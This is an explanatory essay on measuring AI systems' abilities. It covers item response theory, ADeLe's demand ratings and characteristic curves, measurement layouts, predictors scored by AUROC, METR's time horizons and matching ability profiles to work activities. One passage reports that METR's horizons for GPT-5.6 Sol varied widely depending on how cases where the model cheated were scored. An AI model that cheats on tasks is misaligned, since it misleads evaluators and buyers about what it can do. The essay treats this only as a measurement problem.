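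Suppose the average adult answers 50 items correctly on each of two tests, with a standard deviation of 5 on the first and 20 on the second. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a system that answers 60 items correctly on each test outperforms about 98% of adults on the first and 69% on the second. These percentages differ only because adults' scores vary more on the second test.

Percentiles are least informative about abilities that nearly everyone has. If 99% of adults get every question about object permanence right, a system that gets 95% right falls below the first percentile, and so does one that gets 20% right. Systems that beat the best person in the sample also all receive the same percentile, no matter how much they beat that person by.

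The result also depends on who is in the comparison group and what tools they may use. A system will usually look worse if the group is limited to well-educated adults or if people are allowed calculators. Hernández-Orallo thinks that people should have their usual tools in tests, since they normally work with them. He also writes that people remember fewer facts now that they can look them up, so a system's percentile for factual memory could rise over the years without any change in the system.

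He therefore recommends an intrinsic scale, one that doesn't depend on any population. An early attempt was the C-test, which he developed with Minaya-Collado in 1998. Each item was a sequence to complete, and its difficulty was roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that could generate the sequence. People's results correlated strongly with their scores on some IQ tests. But the short Perl program could do slightly better than people on the C-test too, so the intrinsic scale did not prevent the test from overestimating a machine's ability.

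People and machines could be measured on the same scale with different tests, just as a doctor and a baker use different thermometers that both read in degrees. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that different instruments can measure the same ability and that evaluators should choose one that suits the subject. To test spatial ability, for example, a person could drive through a simulated town while a language model answers written questions about the same streets. The evaluator would then need some test-takers who can do both, such as people and models that handle video as well as text, to check that the same level on each test means the same level of ability.

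## How is a level of ability worked out from task results?

To turn test results into a level of ability, an evaluator needs a formula that gives the chance of success on an item at each level. They can then find the level that best fits the results.

### Item response theory

Psychologists often do this with item response theory (IRT), which places a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty on one scale. In the three-parameter version, a test-taker with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

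$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, determines how quickly the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty, and the guess parameter, c, is the chance of success for someone with almost no ability. The two-parameter version leaves out guessing, and the simplest version, the Rasch model, also gives every item the same discrimination.

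Suppose a question about a junction has four answer options, with b = 1, a = 1.5 and c = 0.25.

| Ability | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 26% | 39% | 63% | 86% | 99% |

A driver whose ability equals the difficulty has a chance of about 63%, halfway between the 25% that comes from guessing and 100%.

Ability is easiest to work out from results in the Rasch model, where the best estimate is the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. Suppose a driver attempts three junctions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and clears the first two. At an ability of 0.8, the chances of success are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2, so the estimate is 0.8. Its standard error is about 1.3, so three junctions provide very little information about the driver's ability.

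In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the difficulties either, so IRT estimates them together with the abilities, from a table showing which systems solved which items. Once the difficulties are known, a few well-chosen items can replace a long test. Researchers have used this method to estimate a language model's score on a whole benchmark from a small part of it.

### Why the scale depends on the sample

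The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. The evaluator therefore has to choose a zero, and one common choice is the average ability of the systems in the sample. With that choice, if a much stronger system joins a sample of three, the average rises and the original three get lower ability scores, even though their task results haven't changed.

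| | Weak system | Middling system | Strong system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability among the first three | −1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Ability among all four | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The middling system drops from 0 to −1 even though its answers are the same. This is harmless if everyone knows about it, because the difficulties shift by the same amount and the evaluator can use items that appear in both samples to convert one scale into the other. If the evaluator also uses the spread of the abilities as the unit, the gaps between systems change too.

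A conversion does not work when different systems find different items hard. If ten models without calculators fail most long sums and ten models with calculators then join the sample, the estimated difficulty of the sums will fall. The sums' discrimination may also change, which in the two- and three-parameter versions affects how much each item counts towards a system's estimated ability. Two of the original models could therefore swap places even though their answers have not changed.

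The estimated ability also depends on the items in the test. If the evaluator adds many maps to a test of junctions, the estimate will depend more on map reading. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* describes this dependence on the sample as a particular problem for AI, where developers constantly replace the systems, whereas human populations change much more slowly.

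Standard IRT also can't give a difficulty to an item that nobody has tried. The linear logistic test model, an extension of IRT, solves this by calculating an item's difficulty from its demands. But it estimates only one ability for each system, and it still uses the whole sample to work out how much each demand contributes to difficulty.

### ADeLe's characteristic curves

ADeLe also starts from an item's demands, but it estimates a system's abilities from that system's results alone. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* illustrates the method by estimating how much Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, knows about the natural sciences.

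The evaluator uses GPT-4o's ratings of the items to keep only the 3,785 whose demand for natural-science knowledge is at least as high as any other demand. None of these items is at level 0 or 1.

Next, the evaluator plots the share of items that Llama answered correctly at each level of demand. Success falls as demand rises, so the evaluator fits a logistic curve, which the researchers call a subject characteristic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama, this is 4.3, so we would expect it to solve about half of the items at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

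When fitting the curve, the researchers give equal weight to every level with at least 100 items and less weight to levels with fewer. They also add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half of the total weight, so that the curve eventually falls.

### Does the ability stay fixed when the items change?

Llama's average accuracy on these items is 62%. The researchers point out that repeating the 699 level-5 items 500 times would bring the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. They conclude that ability is a property of the system and, unlike performance, does not depend on the mix of items.

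The arithmetic is right. The repeated items would make up about 99% of the enlarged set, so the average would nearly equal the success rate at level 5. The curve would not move, because that success rate would stay the same and level 5 would get no extra weight in the fit.

However, this is an easy test to pass. Averaging the accuracies at each level would also give a figure that repeated items don't affect. The example shows the benefit of giving every level equal weight, but not that the curve measures a property of the system. Repeating items at a level with fewer than 100 items could even move the curve, because that level would gain weight.

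Adding different items is a harder test. Suppose a system succeeds on 73% of items at level 3 and 27% at level 5. The evaluator draws a logistic curve through these two points, and it crosses 50% at level 4. The evaluator then replaces the level 5 items with others that GPT-4o also rates as level 5.

| Success on the new level 5 items | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| 12% | 3.7 |
| 27% | 4.0 |
| 40% | 4.4 |

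The ability therefore stays fixed only if items with the same rating are, on average, equally hard for the system. The ratings must also mean the same thing in every benchmark.

The estimated level of ability also depends on the items' other demands. Suppose a system knows a lot of science but reasons poorly, and at level 4 it solves 80% of the science items that need little reasoning and 20% of those that need a lot. If the two kinds are equally common, it solves 50% of the items at that level. If four in five need little reasoning, it solves 68%, and its estimated knowledge of science will be higher. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* acknowledges that the method depends on how the demands correlate across the chosen items.

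Guessing can also raise the estimate, because the curve has no parameter for it. If every item had four options and the curve for real knowledge had a slope of 1, the system would answer 50% correctly about 0.7 levels above where it knew half the answers.

Some of the strongest models still solve more than half of the items at level 5, the highest level in the set. Their abilities are above 5, so estimating them depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data. Harder items would improve these estimates and might change them.

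The claim that ability levels don't depend on other systems is much stronger. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* quotes the researchers' conclusion that their method addresses overfitting to specific populations of AI systems. Llama's level of 4.3 would stay the same if new models were released, whereas an IRT estimate can change when someone recalculates it with those models included.

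### Ability profiles of 15 language models

The 18 curves, one for each demand, give a model's ability profile. The researchers produced profiles for 15 language models, which newer models have since surpassed. OpenAI's o1 had the highest abilities overall, and the much older Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 had very low abilities.

Levels of knowledge depended mostly on model size. They were lower in small models, including distilled ones, which learn from the output of a larger model. Models that reason step by step before answering did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and modelling other minds. The last result is less certain because it is based on only about 300 items.

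The steeper the curve, the better a system's ability level predicts which items it will solve. With a slope of 2, a system succeeds on only 12% of items one level above its ability, but with a slope of 0.5, it succeeds on 38%. The curves for attention were steep, so most models succeeded on nearly all the easy items and failed nearly all the hard ones. The curves for knowledge of the social sciences were flatter, so a model's level is a weaker guide to which items it will solve.

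ADeLe-Light, a smaller version of the item set, mostly leaves out items whose demand profiles duplicate those of others. It produced nearly the same ability profiles as the full set. This is better evidence of stability than the example with repeated items, although both sets come from the same 20 benchmarks.

### Measurement layouts

ADeLe estimates one ability at a time and limits the influence of the others by excluding some items. A measurement layout instead estimates several abilities together from the pattern of successes and failures across all items.

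Suppose a robot fails to fetch a ball that has rolled behind a wall. It may lack object permanence, or it may be unable to get around the wall. An evaluator can separate these explanations by also testing whether the robot can get around the wall when the ball stays visible. Assume the robot has a 50% chance of having each ability, and that it succeeds at a task 90% of the time if it has every ability the task needs and 10% of the time otherwise.

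| Results | Probability that the robot has object permanence |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 50% |
| Fails with the hidden ball | 36% |
| Fails with the hidden ball, succeeds with the visible one | 17% |
| Fails with both | 48% |

After the second failure, little reason remains for the suspicion about the robot, because poor navigation would explain both results. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* calls this kind of inference triangulation.

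With a measurement layout, the evaluator applies the same reasoning to many items and estimates levels of ability instead of answering yes or no. The evaluator draws a diagram of everything that should affect the result, including the features of each item, the system's abilities, any biases such as a preference for turning left, and random noise. Each arrow has a formula. If a task needs both sight and navigation, for example, the evaluator can multiply the two chances of success, because a robot that can't see where the ball is gains little from good navigation. A computer program then finds the ability levels that fit the results and reports how uncertain they are.

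One of the paper's experiments used a layout to measure object permanence in 30 simulated agents. The tasks came from a test set in which an agent moves around a three-dimensional space to find a reward. The layout included seven abilities: object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and lava. Each task's demand for object permanence was the number of possible hiding places multiplied by the time the reward was out of sight.

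The researchers split into two teams. Team A invented the agents and simulated their results. Some agents had object permanence but also a specific weakness, others had it only in certain situations, and some were "fraudsters" that followed a simple strategy, such as going to the last place where the reward had been visible. Team B received the results without these descriptions and used the layout to work out what each agent could do.

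Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly and was particularly good at finding a specific weakness. But it did not identify the fraudsters. The layout did not represent their strategies, so it counted their successes as evidence of object permanence.

Another agent had reliable object permanence only when the reward was under a cup, and it passed 10% of the other tasks. The layout didn't record the type of task, so Team B concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. The mistake was reasonable because all the object-permanence tasks without cups had platforms.

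Estimates were more accurate overall when the layout included all the features that an agent's behaviour depended on. For the 13 agents that met this condition, the typical error in the estimated level of object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 across all 30 agents. Their error for vision was larger, however, at 0.24 compared with 0.16.

Unlike IRT, a measurement layout can produce a profile from one system's results, but it needs many varied items and someone who knows the tasks well enough to draw the diagram. If the diagram leaves out something that affects the results, such as the fraudsters' strategies, the layout will give the wrong level for some ability.

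### Profiles of six AI systems

In a study published in August 2026, Prunty and colleagues combined rated demands with a measurement layout. They gave six AI systems 19,535 items from 22 benchmarks and estimated the eight abilities that remained after the merging. For each demand, they averaged the ratings from their two language models.

Their layout combines the margins with the soft minimum. It starts from the assumption that each ability is probably around 3, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The results then move the estimates up or down. Unlike the demands, the estimates can be below 0 or above 5.

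| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.34 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 2.95 |
| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 2.59 | 4.32 |
| Language | 5.03 | 4.96 | 2.90 | 4.93 | 2.22 | 4.07 |
| Information integration and control | 4.90 | 5.06 | 2.92 | 2.21 | 4.19 | 2.91 |
| Episodic memory | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 2.98 | 4.51 | 3.06 |
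| Action planning and simulation | 4.25 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 2.31 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 2.05 | 1.30 | −0.51 |
| Object permanence | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.34 | 1.58 |
| **Average ability** | **3.70** | **3.38** | **2.88** | **2.79** | **2.75** | **2.58** |
| **Items correct** | **73.3%** | **68.4%** | **61.8%** | **48.7%** | **56.0%** | **44.8%** |

The two Gemini 3 models have the highest average abilities. They lead mainly in integrating information and in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost two levels ahead of the next system. They have no such lead in semantic memory, the memory for facts. This breakdown is more useful to a buyer than the difference between 73.3% and 68.4%, because it suggests which kinds of work would benefit from the stronger model.

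Prunty and colleagues also conclude that the six profiles have very similar shapes. Semantic memory is the strongest ability of five systems, and object permanence and instrumental reasoning are generally among the weakest. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is about three levels below the others in semantic memory, and GPT-5-nano and o4-mini are much weaker in language than the rest.

Comparisons down a column need more caution than those along a row, because the same level may not mean the same difficulty for different abilities. A low figure for object permanence could mean that the systems are bad at it, or that its rubric gives low ratings to quite hard items. The systems were least accurate (45.8%) on items that require object permanence, but those items require other abilities too.

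It is also surprising that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got the fewest items right, has by far the highest level of object permanence, and that GPT-4o-mini leads in instrumental reasoning. These may be real strengths, but the results do not separate object permanence well from the other abilities. Its estimate had an average absolute correlation of 0.73 with the estimate for at least one other ability, so different combinations of the two levels would explain the answers almost equally well.

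The highest levels are also hard to measure when most items demand much lower ones. Every item requires language, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2. Suppose an item demands language at level 2 and another ability at exactly the system's level, a margin of 0. With an intercept of 0, raising the system's language ability from 5 to 6 would raise its predicted chance of success from 65.6% to 66.3%. Almost 20,000 items are enough to detect a difference that small, but a slight error in the ratings or the formula could also produce it.

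### Recovering the profiles of 20 simulated agents

Nobody knows the true abilities of these six systems, so Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated agents whose abilities they had chosen at random. They simulated each agent's answers to the items, estimated its abilities from those answers, and compared the estimates with the true values. On average, the agents got 60% of the items right.

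The researchers first used the simulations to choose a temperature for the soft minimum. At a temperature of 0, where the formula averages the margins, the correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.61 for information integration and control and 0.67 for language. Almost every item demands both abilities, which makes their contributions hard to separate. At a temperature of 1, these correlations rose to 0.83 and 0.90, although the correlation for instrumental reasoning fell from 0.89 to 0.76. A temperature of 2 gave a slightly better average across the eight abilities, but the researchers chose 1 because the lowest of the eight correlations was highest at that temperature.

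They then compared three ways of handling the intercept. The overall level of a profile is the agent's average across abilities, and its shape is how far each ability lies above or below that average.

| Correlation between true and estimated values | Separate intercept for each agent | One shared intercept | True intercept supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overall level | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

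With separate intercepts, a high overall level has the same effect as a high intercept. Suppose one driver has a spatial ability of 4, a reaction speed of 3 and an intercept of 0, while another has 5, 4 and −1. At a junction that demands both abilities, the second driver's margins are each 1 higher, but the lower intercept cancels the advantage. The two drivers have the same chance of success at every such junction, so no number of tests could distinguish them. The shape can still be estimated, because both drivers' spatial ability is 1 higher than their reaction speed.

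If the two drivers must share an intercept, their chances of success differ, so the results can show which has the higher overall level. This matters when someone uses the profiles to choose a system. Prunty and colleagues rated the agents' suitability for various kinds of work, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones when the agents shared an intercept, but only 0.14 when they had separate intercepts.

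The shared intercept makes the overall levels relative to the other systems in the study. Prunty and colleagues warn that adding or removing a system may shift all the levels, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 3.70 can't be compared with an average from a separate study. IRT has the same weakness.

### From simulated agents to real systems

Prunty and colleagues say their simulations show that the method can recover abilities when its assumptions are true, but not that the assumptions are true of real tasks. They used the same formula to produce the simulated answers and interpret them. The agents' answers also followed the demand ratings exactly, and all the agents really did have the same intercept.

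A wrong formula could pass this test. Suppose that on real roads only the weakest ability matters, and a driver has margins of +4 for spatial ability and −1 for reaction speed. With an intercept of 0, the driver clears 27% of junctions. An evaluator who knows the spatial margin but assumes the soft minimum would infer a reaction margin of −1.7 from this figure, underestimating the driver's reaction speed by 0.7 levels. The simulations could not reveal this mistake, because the simulated agents also follow the soft minimum.

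The shared intercept could also be wrong for real systems. If only one system often gives its answers in a format that the scoring program can't read, a shared intercept will make that system's abilities look lower than they are. A separate intercept for each system could allow for this.

The simulated abilities ranged from 1.08 to 4.60, but 18 of the 48 estimates for the real systems fall outside that range. For semantic memory, five of the six real systems are above 5.7, while no simulated agent was above 4.3. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how accurate the method is at the levels it estimates for many real abilities. The real results also separated the abilities less well. By one measure, they distinguished an average of 5.2 of the eight abilities independently, compared with 6.7 for the simulated agents.

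Evaluators could simulate agents with one formula and estimate their abilities with another to see how much a wrong formula affects the estimates. They could also change a real system in a way that should affect only one ability. For example, adding a program that tracks hidden objects should raise the system's level of object permanence and leave its language and semantic memory unchanged. If the estimates for those two abilities also rose, the method would be attributing some of the effect to the wrong abilities.

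## Do ability measures predict new tasks better than task scores do?

Researchers can test an ability measure by hiding some of a system's results, predicting them from the rest, and comparing the predictions with the hidden results. The test is hardest when they hide every result from a task or benchmark, because the predictor then has no earlier score on it to use.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports such an experiment on 15 language models and ADeLe's 16,108 items, which come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each model, the researchers trained three predictors to estimate its chance of success on an item without running the model.

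The demand-based predictor receives each item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability. It is a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, and it learns from the model's other results how these 19 numbers relate to success. The word-based predictor is also a random forest, but it receives an average of numerical representations of the item's words. The text-based predictor is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model trained further to predict the result from the item's text.

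To test predictions on familiar tasks, the researchers hid a tenth of the items at a time, so the predictors had learned from other items in the same tasks. For unseen tasks they hid whole tasks, and for unseen benchmarks they hid whole benchmarks.

### How well the predictors ranked the items

The main measure of predictive success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen item the model solved a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen item it failed, with ties counted as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

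Suppose a self-driving system attempts five junctions.

| Junction | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success | 90% | 70% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Result | cleared | cleared | cleared | failed | failed |

There are six ways to pair a cleared junction with a failed one. The predictor ranks five of these pairs correctly and reverses only C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

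The March 2025 preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives these averages across the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones:

| AUROC | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand-based predictor | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Text-based predictor | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word-based predictor | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

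The version *Nature* published in April 2026 gives the same results for the demand-based predictor, rounded to 0.84, 0.81 and 0.75. Its figures for the other predictors on unseen tasks also match.

On familiar tasks, the text-based predictor did as well as the demand-based one, but it took about 300 GPU hours for each model, compared with about four seconds for the demand-based one once the items had ratings. The demand-based predictor did better on new material. On unseen benchmarks, the word-based predictor did slightly worse than chance.

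On unseen benchmarks, the demand-based predictor's lead over the text-based one varied by model. It was 0.826 to 0.740 for GPT-4o, but only 0.710 to 0.704 for o1, the most accurate model in the study. The researchers attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard items. Today's models are stronger still, so the result for o1 may be a better guide to them than the result for GPT-4o.

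GPT-4o rated the items and was also the most predictable model on familiar tasks. This may not be because its ratings reflect its own weaknesses, since the two predictors that don't use the ratings also did best on GPT-4o. Another possible reason is that the researchers removed about 12% of the items because two automatic graders could not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. In a separate check, ratings from DeepSeek-V3 gave similarly good predictions.

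The "unseen" benchmarks may also not have been entirely new. The 20 benchmarks came from only nine papers, so a hidden benchmark could closely resemble some of the others. The researchers kept only questions with an objective answer that a program could check, so the experiment provides little evidence about predicting success on a week-long project or a conversation with a customer.

### Ranking, calibration and accuracy

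A predictor can rank items well and still give the wrong probabilities. If it assigns a 99% chance of success to every item the model solved and 98% to every item it failed, its AUROC is 1, but the 98% predictions are badly wrong. The researchers therefore also measured calibration by sorting the predictions into ten bands and comparing the average predicted chance in each band with the share of its items that the model solved.

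The demand-based predictor's average gap was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on unseen tasks and 4 on unseen benchmarks. On unseen benchmarks, the gap was 11 points for the word-based predictor and 12 for the text-based one. The demand-based predictor's advantage is larger by this measure than by AUROC, which matters to a user who wants to know how many failures to expect.

In an announcement on Microsoft's website, the ADeLe Team claims "~88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 perform on new tasks. The closest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for the largest Llama model on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the AUROCs were 0.852 and 0.843.

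An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are correct. For example, o1 solved 84.3% of ADeLe's items, so someone who always predicted success would be right 84.3% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

### Are task scores really no better than a coin?

The researchers describe average accuracy as the natural baseline and give its AUROC as 0.5. This follows from the definition of AUROC, because if a model solves 71% of the items and the predictor assigns 71% to each of them, every solved item ties with every unsolved one.

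Someone with access to separate task scores could do much better on familiar tasks. Suppose a system clears 95 of 100 easy junctions and 35 of 100 hard ones. Predicting a 95% chance of success for every easy junction and 35% for every hard one gives an AUROC of 0.83, using only the group each junction belongs to. GPT-4o's scores on ADeLe's benchmarks differ at least as much, with about 27% on ChemLLMBench and 99% on Date Arithmetic, so an evaluator could often predict its results from the name of the benchmark.

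The 0.5 therefore reflects how little we can learn about individual items from a single overall average. Task scores can still be useful, and for a familiar task the earlier score may be all a user needs. A new task has no earlier score, so the user has to guess which old task it resembles. Demand ratings make that comparison systematic, so the results on unseen tasks and benchmarks are the stronger argument for using these ratings.

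### Good predictions don't prove that the abilities exist

The demand-based predictor learns directly from the ratings and the model's past results, without using the model's ability profile. Its success therefore shows that the ratings contain information about what makes items hard, but they could do so even if the names of the abilities were wrong. For example, ratings of road junctions for "spatial demand" and "patience demand" might predict a driver's failures well even if both ratings depended on the amount of traffic.

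In the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the researchers repeated the experiment with fewer ratings.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader ones | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most informative | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
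| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

Three item features that are not cognitive abilities (how unusual, how long and how hard to guess the item is) account for about 70% of the predictions' improvement over chance on familiar tasks and a little under 60% on unseen benchmarks. However, the other ratings predict almost as well without them, so the ratings of ability and knowledge demands are also informative.

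The main paper claims that its full list predicts and explains better than any subset or rival list, with "none of them coming close". That is hard to reconcile with the prediction results in the table, where six ratings did almost as well as 19 on unseen benchmarks, although the researchers had chosen the six after seeing which ones mattered most. They reply that different families of models depend on different ratings. Logical reasoning and volume were among the most informative for some families but not for others, so a short list that suits today's models may not suit the next ones. This is a good reason to keep measuring many demands, but it doesn't show that each one corresponds to a separate ability.

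### Predicting from the ability levels

The supplement also describes a predictor that does use the ability profile. It takes the margin between the system's ability and the item's demand on each of the 18 scales, converts each margin into a chance of success with the logistic curve, and combines the results:

$$S = \left(\frac{p_1^{\,r} + p_2^{\,r} + \dots + p_{18}^{\,r} + g^{\,r}}{19}\right)^{1/r}$$

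Here S is the prediction, p₁ to p₁₈ are the chances from the 18 margins, and g measures, from 0 to 1, how easy the answer is to guess. With r = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and lower values of r give more weight to the lowest chances, so weaknesses affect the prediction more.

Of the three values the researchers tried, r = 0.25 worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.757. This is evidence that the ability levels themselves contain useful information, but the AUROC is well below the demand-based predictor's 0.839 on familiar tasks, and the average calibration gap was about 11 percentage points. The supplement gives no separate results for unseen tasks, so the 0.757 AUROC doesn't show how well an ability profile predicts performance on new ones.

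The formula can understate the effect of a single missing ability. Ignoring guessing, it gives a system with a margin of +2 on all 18 scales an 88% chance of solving an item. If one margin fell to −2, the prediction would drop only to 81%, although that margin alone gives a chance of 12%. The 81% is too optimistic if the item can't be solved without that ability.

The formula also allows a comparison with two other ways of describing tasks, and ADeLe's list did better than both. The best AUROC was 0.700 with Bloom's taxonomy, which divides educational goals into six levels such as comprehension and analysis, and 0.671 with a list of six common uses of AI, such as summarising and technical assistance. But the ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of a list is "not that relevant" as long as researchers build predictive models and use them to select the dimensions that matter. If so, good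 predictions are weak evidence for any particular list of abilities.

### The case for testing the task itself

A buyer who knows what a system will be used for can often test it on that task. For example, a bus company with one route should test a self-driving system on that route. If the system completes 180 of 200 representative trips without help, its estimated success rate is 90%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. This estimate doesn't require deciding whether the driving demanded attention or spatial reasoning. The ADeLe Team accepts that overall scores are useful for judging performance on a specific task if the test conditions match those of deployment.

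Direct tests have limits too. Even after 200 trips without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5%, which may be too high for a bus. The result also stops being representative if the company adds a route or the supplier updates the software.

Claims about a broad ability need much more evidence than claims about one task. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji and colleagues criticise researchers for presenting a few narrow datasets as measures of general progress in areas such as vision and language. A high score on one collection of photographs is evidence of how well a model handles photographs of that kind, and calling it "visual understanding" makes a broader, untested claim. The criticism also applies to ability profiles, because a model's level for spatial reasoning still comes from a limited set of written questions.

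OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, broadens the sample of tasks without trying to measure abilities. It covers work from 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, with a human expert's, without being told which is which. An employer can interpret the result without a theory of cognition. But an occupation involves far more than the sampled tasks, and the employer can't tell from a poor legal brief which ability the model lacked, so they would still have to guess how it would do on a different kind of brief.

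### METR's time horizon

METR, which evaluates AI models, uses a measure that falls between a task score and an ability profile. It places tasks on a single scale according to how long skilled people need to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people four hours, however quickly it finishes them. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work.

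In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures. With h for the model's horizon, t for the human time and β for the steepness of the curve,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

The formula has the same structure as a comparison between ability and demand, with the logarithm of human time as the only demand. If a model has a four-hour horizon and β is 0.6, it has a 77% chance of succeeding on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on a 16-hour task.

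The ADeLe Team considers the horizon similar to its own volume scale and objects that one dimension explains and predicts too little. Fixing a program and preparing a tax return might both take a person two hours but require different knowledge, and a model could be good at only one of them. The horizon would predict the same chance of success on both. ADeLe's results support the general point, because adding other ratings to volume, atypicality and unguessability improved the predictions. But these results come from questions with short, checkable answers, so they don't show how much the extra ratings would help with METR's longer tasks.

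Human time has the advantage that other researchers can check it. If they doubt that a task takes two hours, they can time more people doing it, whereas they can check a rating of an item's demand for metacognition only by collecting more ratings. Human time still depends on who does the task, since an engineer who wrote a program may fix it much faster than one who has never seen it. It is also expensive to measure for tasks that take weeks.

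Even when a scale has clear units, people can disagree about what counts as success. In June 2026, METR reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cases where the model cheated. It considered none of them robust. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, so a buyer who saw only one could badly misjudge what the model can do.

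### Matching profiles to work activities

Companies often have to decide where to try AI before they have a test for each possible use. Prunty and colleagues propose comparing a system's ability profile with the abilities each work activity requires. They asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each ability was for their work activities. The suitability score gives more weight to a system's level on the abilities that matter most for the activity.

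This division of labour is sensible because employees know their own work better than they know the latest models. Their ratings may also last longer, since job requirements usually change more slowly than AI does. When a new model comes out, researchers can profile it and reuse the ratings, whereas a forecast about whether current AI can do the job would need replacing.

The drawback is that the weights reflect how important an ability is to a task, but not what level of it the task requires. Answering a routine email and drafting an international treaty both depend heavily on language, so they could receive similar weights, although the treaty requires a much higher level of language ability. A system could therefore get similar suitability scores for both tasks and succeed only at the email.

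A suitability score can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose, in a simplified example, that an activity's weights are 50% language, 40% planning and 10% object permanence. With the levels that Prunty and colleagues estimated for Gemini 3.1 Pro (5.03, 4.25 and 0.27, using their merged planning ability), the weighted average is 4.24. If the activity requires object permanence at level 3, the system will probably fail despite its high average, because it is almost three levels short on that ability.

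To avoid both problems, the researchers would need to rate the demands of individual pieces of work, as they did for benchmark items. They consider this impractical for most organisations, because employees would have to rate a huge number of cases and suitable collections of workplace tasks rarely exist. They therefore present the scores as a guide to which uses deserve a pilot, and compare them to an aptitude test that helps an employer shortlist applicants but doesn't replace a probationary period. An employer can use the scores to judge that one activity is more promising than another, but not to conclude that the system will succeed 80% of the time.

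The scores may also distinguish less between activities than an employer would like. Prunty and colleagues found that the activities shared a common core of important abilities. If most activities depend on the same abilities to a similar degree, the system that scores highest for one will usually score highest for the others.

### Choosing between the approaches

If a model has one stable, known use, a direct test on representative cases is usually the best evidence. GDPval is more useful for a broad view of how models perform on professional work, and a time horizon is more useful for tracking progress on similar tasks that vary in length, but neither replaces a trial in a particular workplace.

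Demand-based predictions are most useful when requests vary and a mistake has serious consequences. Suppose a help desk receives 1,000 questions and its model answers 80% correctly. From that average, the manager can expect 200 mistakes but can't tell which questions the model will get wrong. A well-calibrated predictor might give 600 of the questions a 95% chance of success and the other 400 a 57.5% chance. The overall average is still 80%, but the manager can now send those 400 to staff and expect about 30 mistakes among the rest.

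Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably. The help desk would still need to check the predictor on its own questions first. If those questions differ greatly from ADeLe's, the group with a predicted success rate of 95% may contain far more than 30 mistakes.
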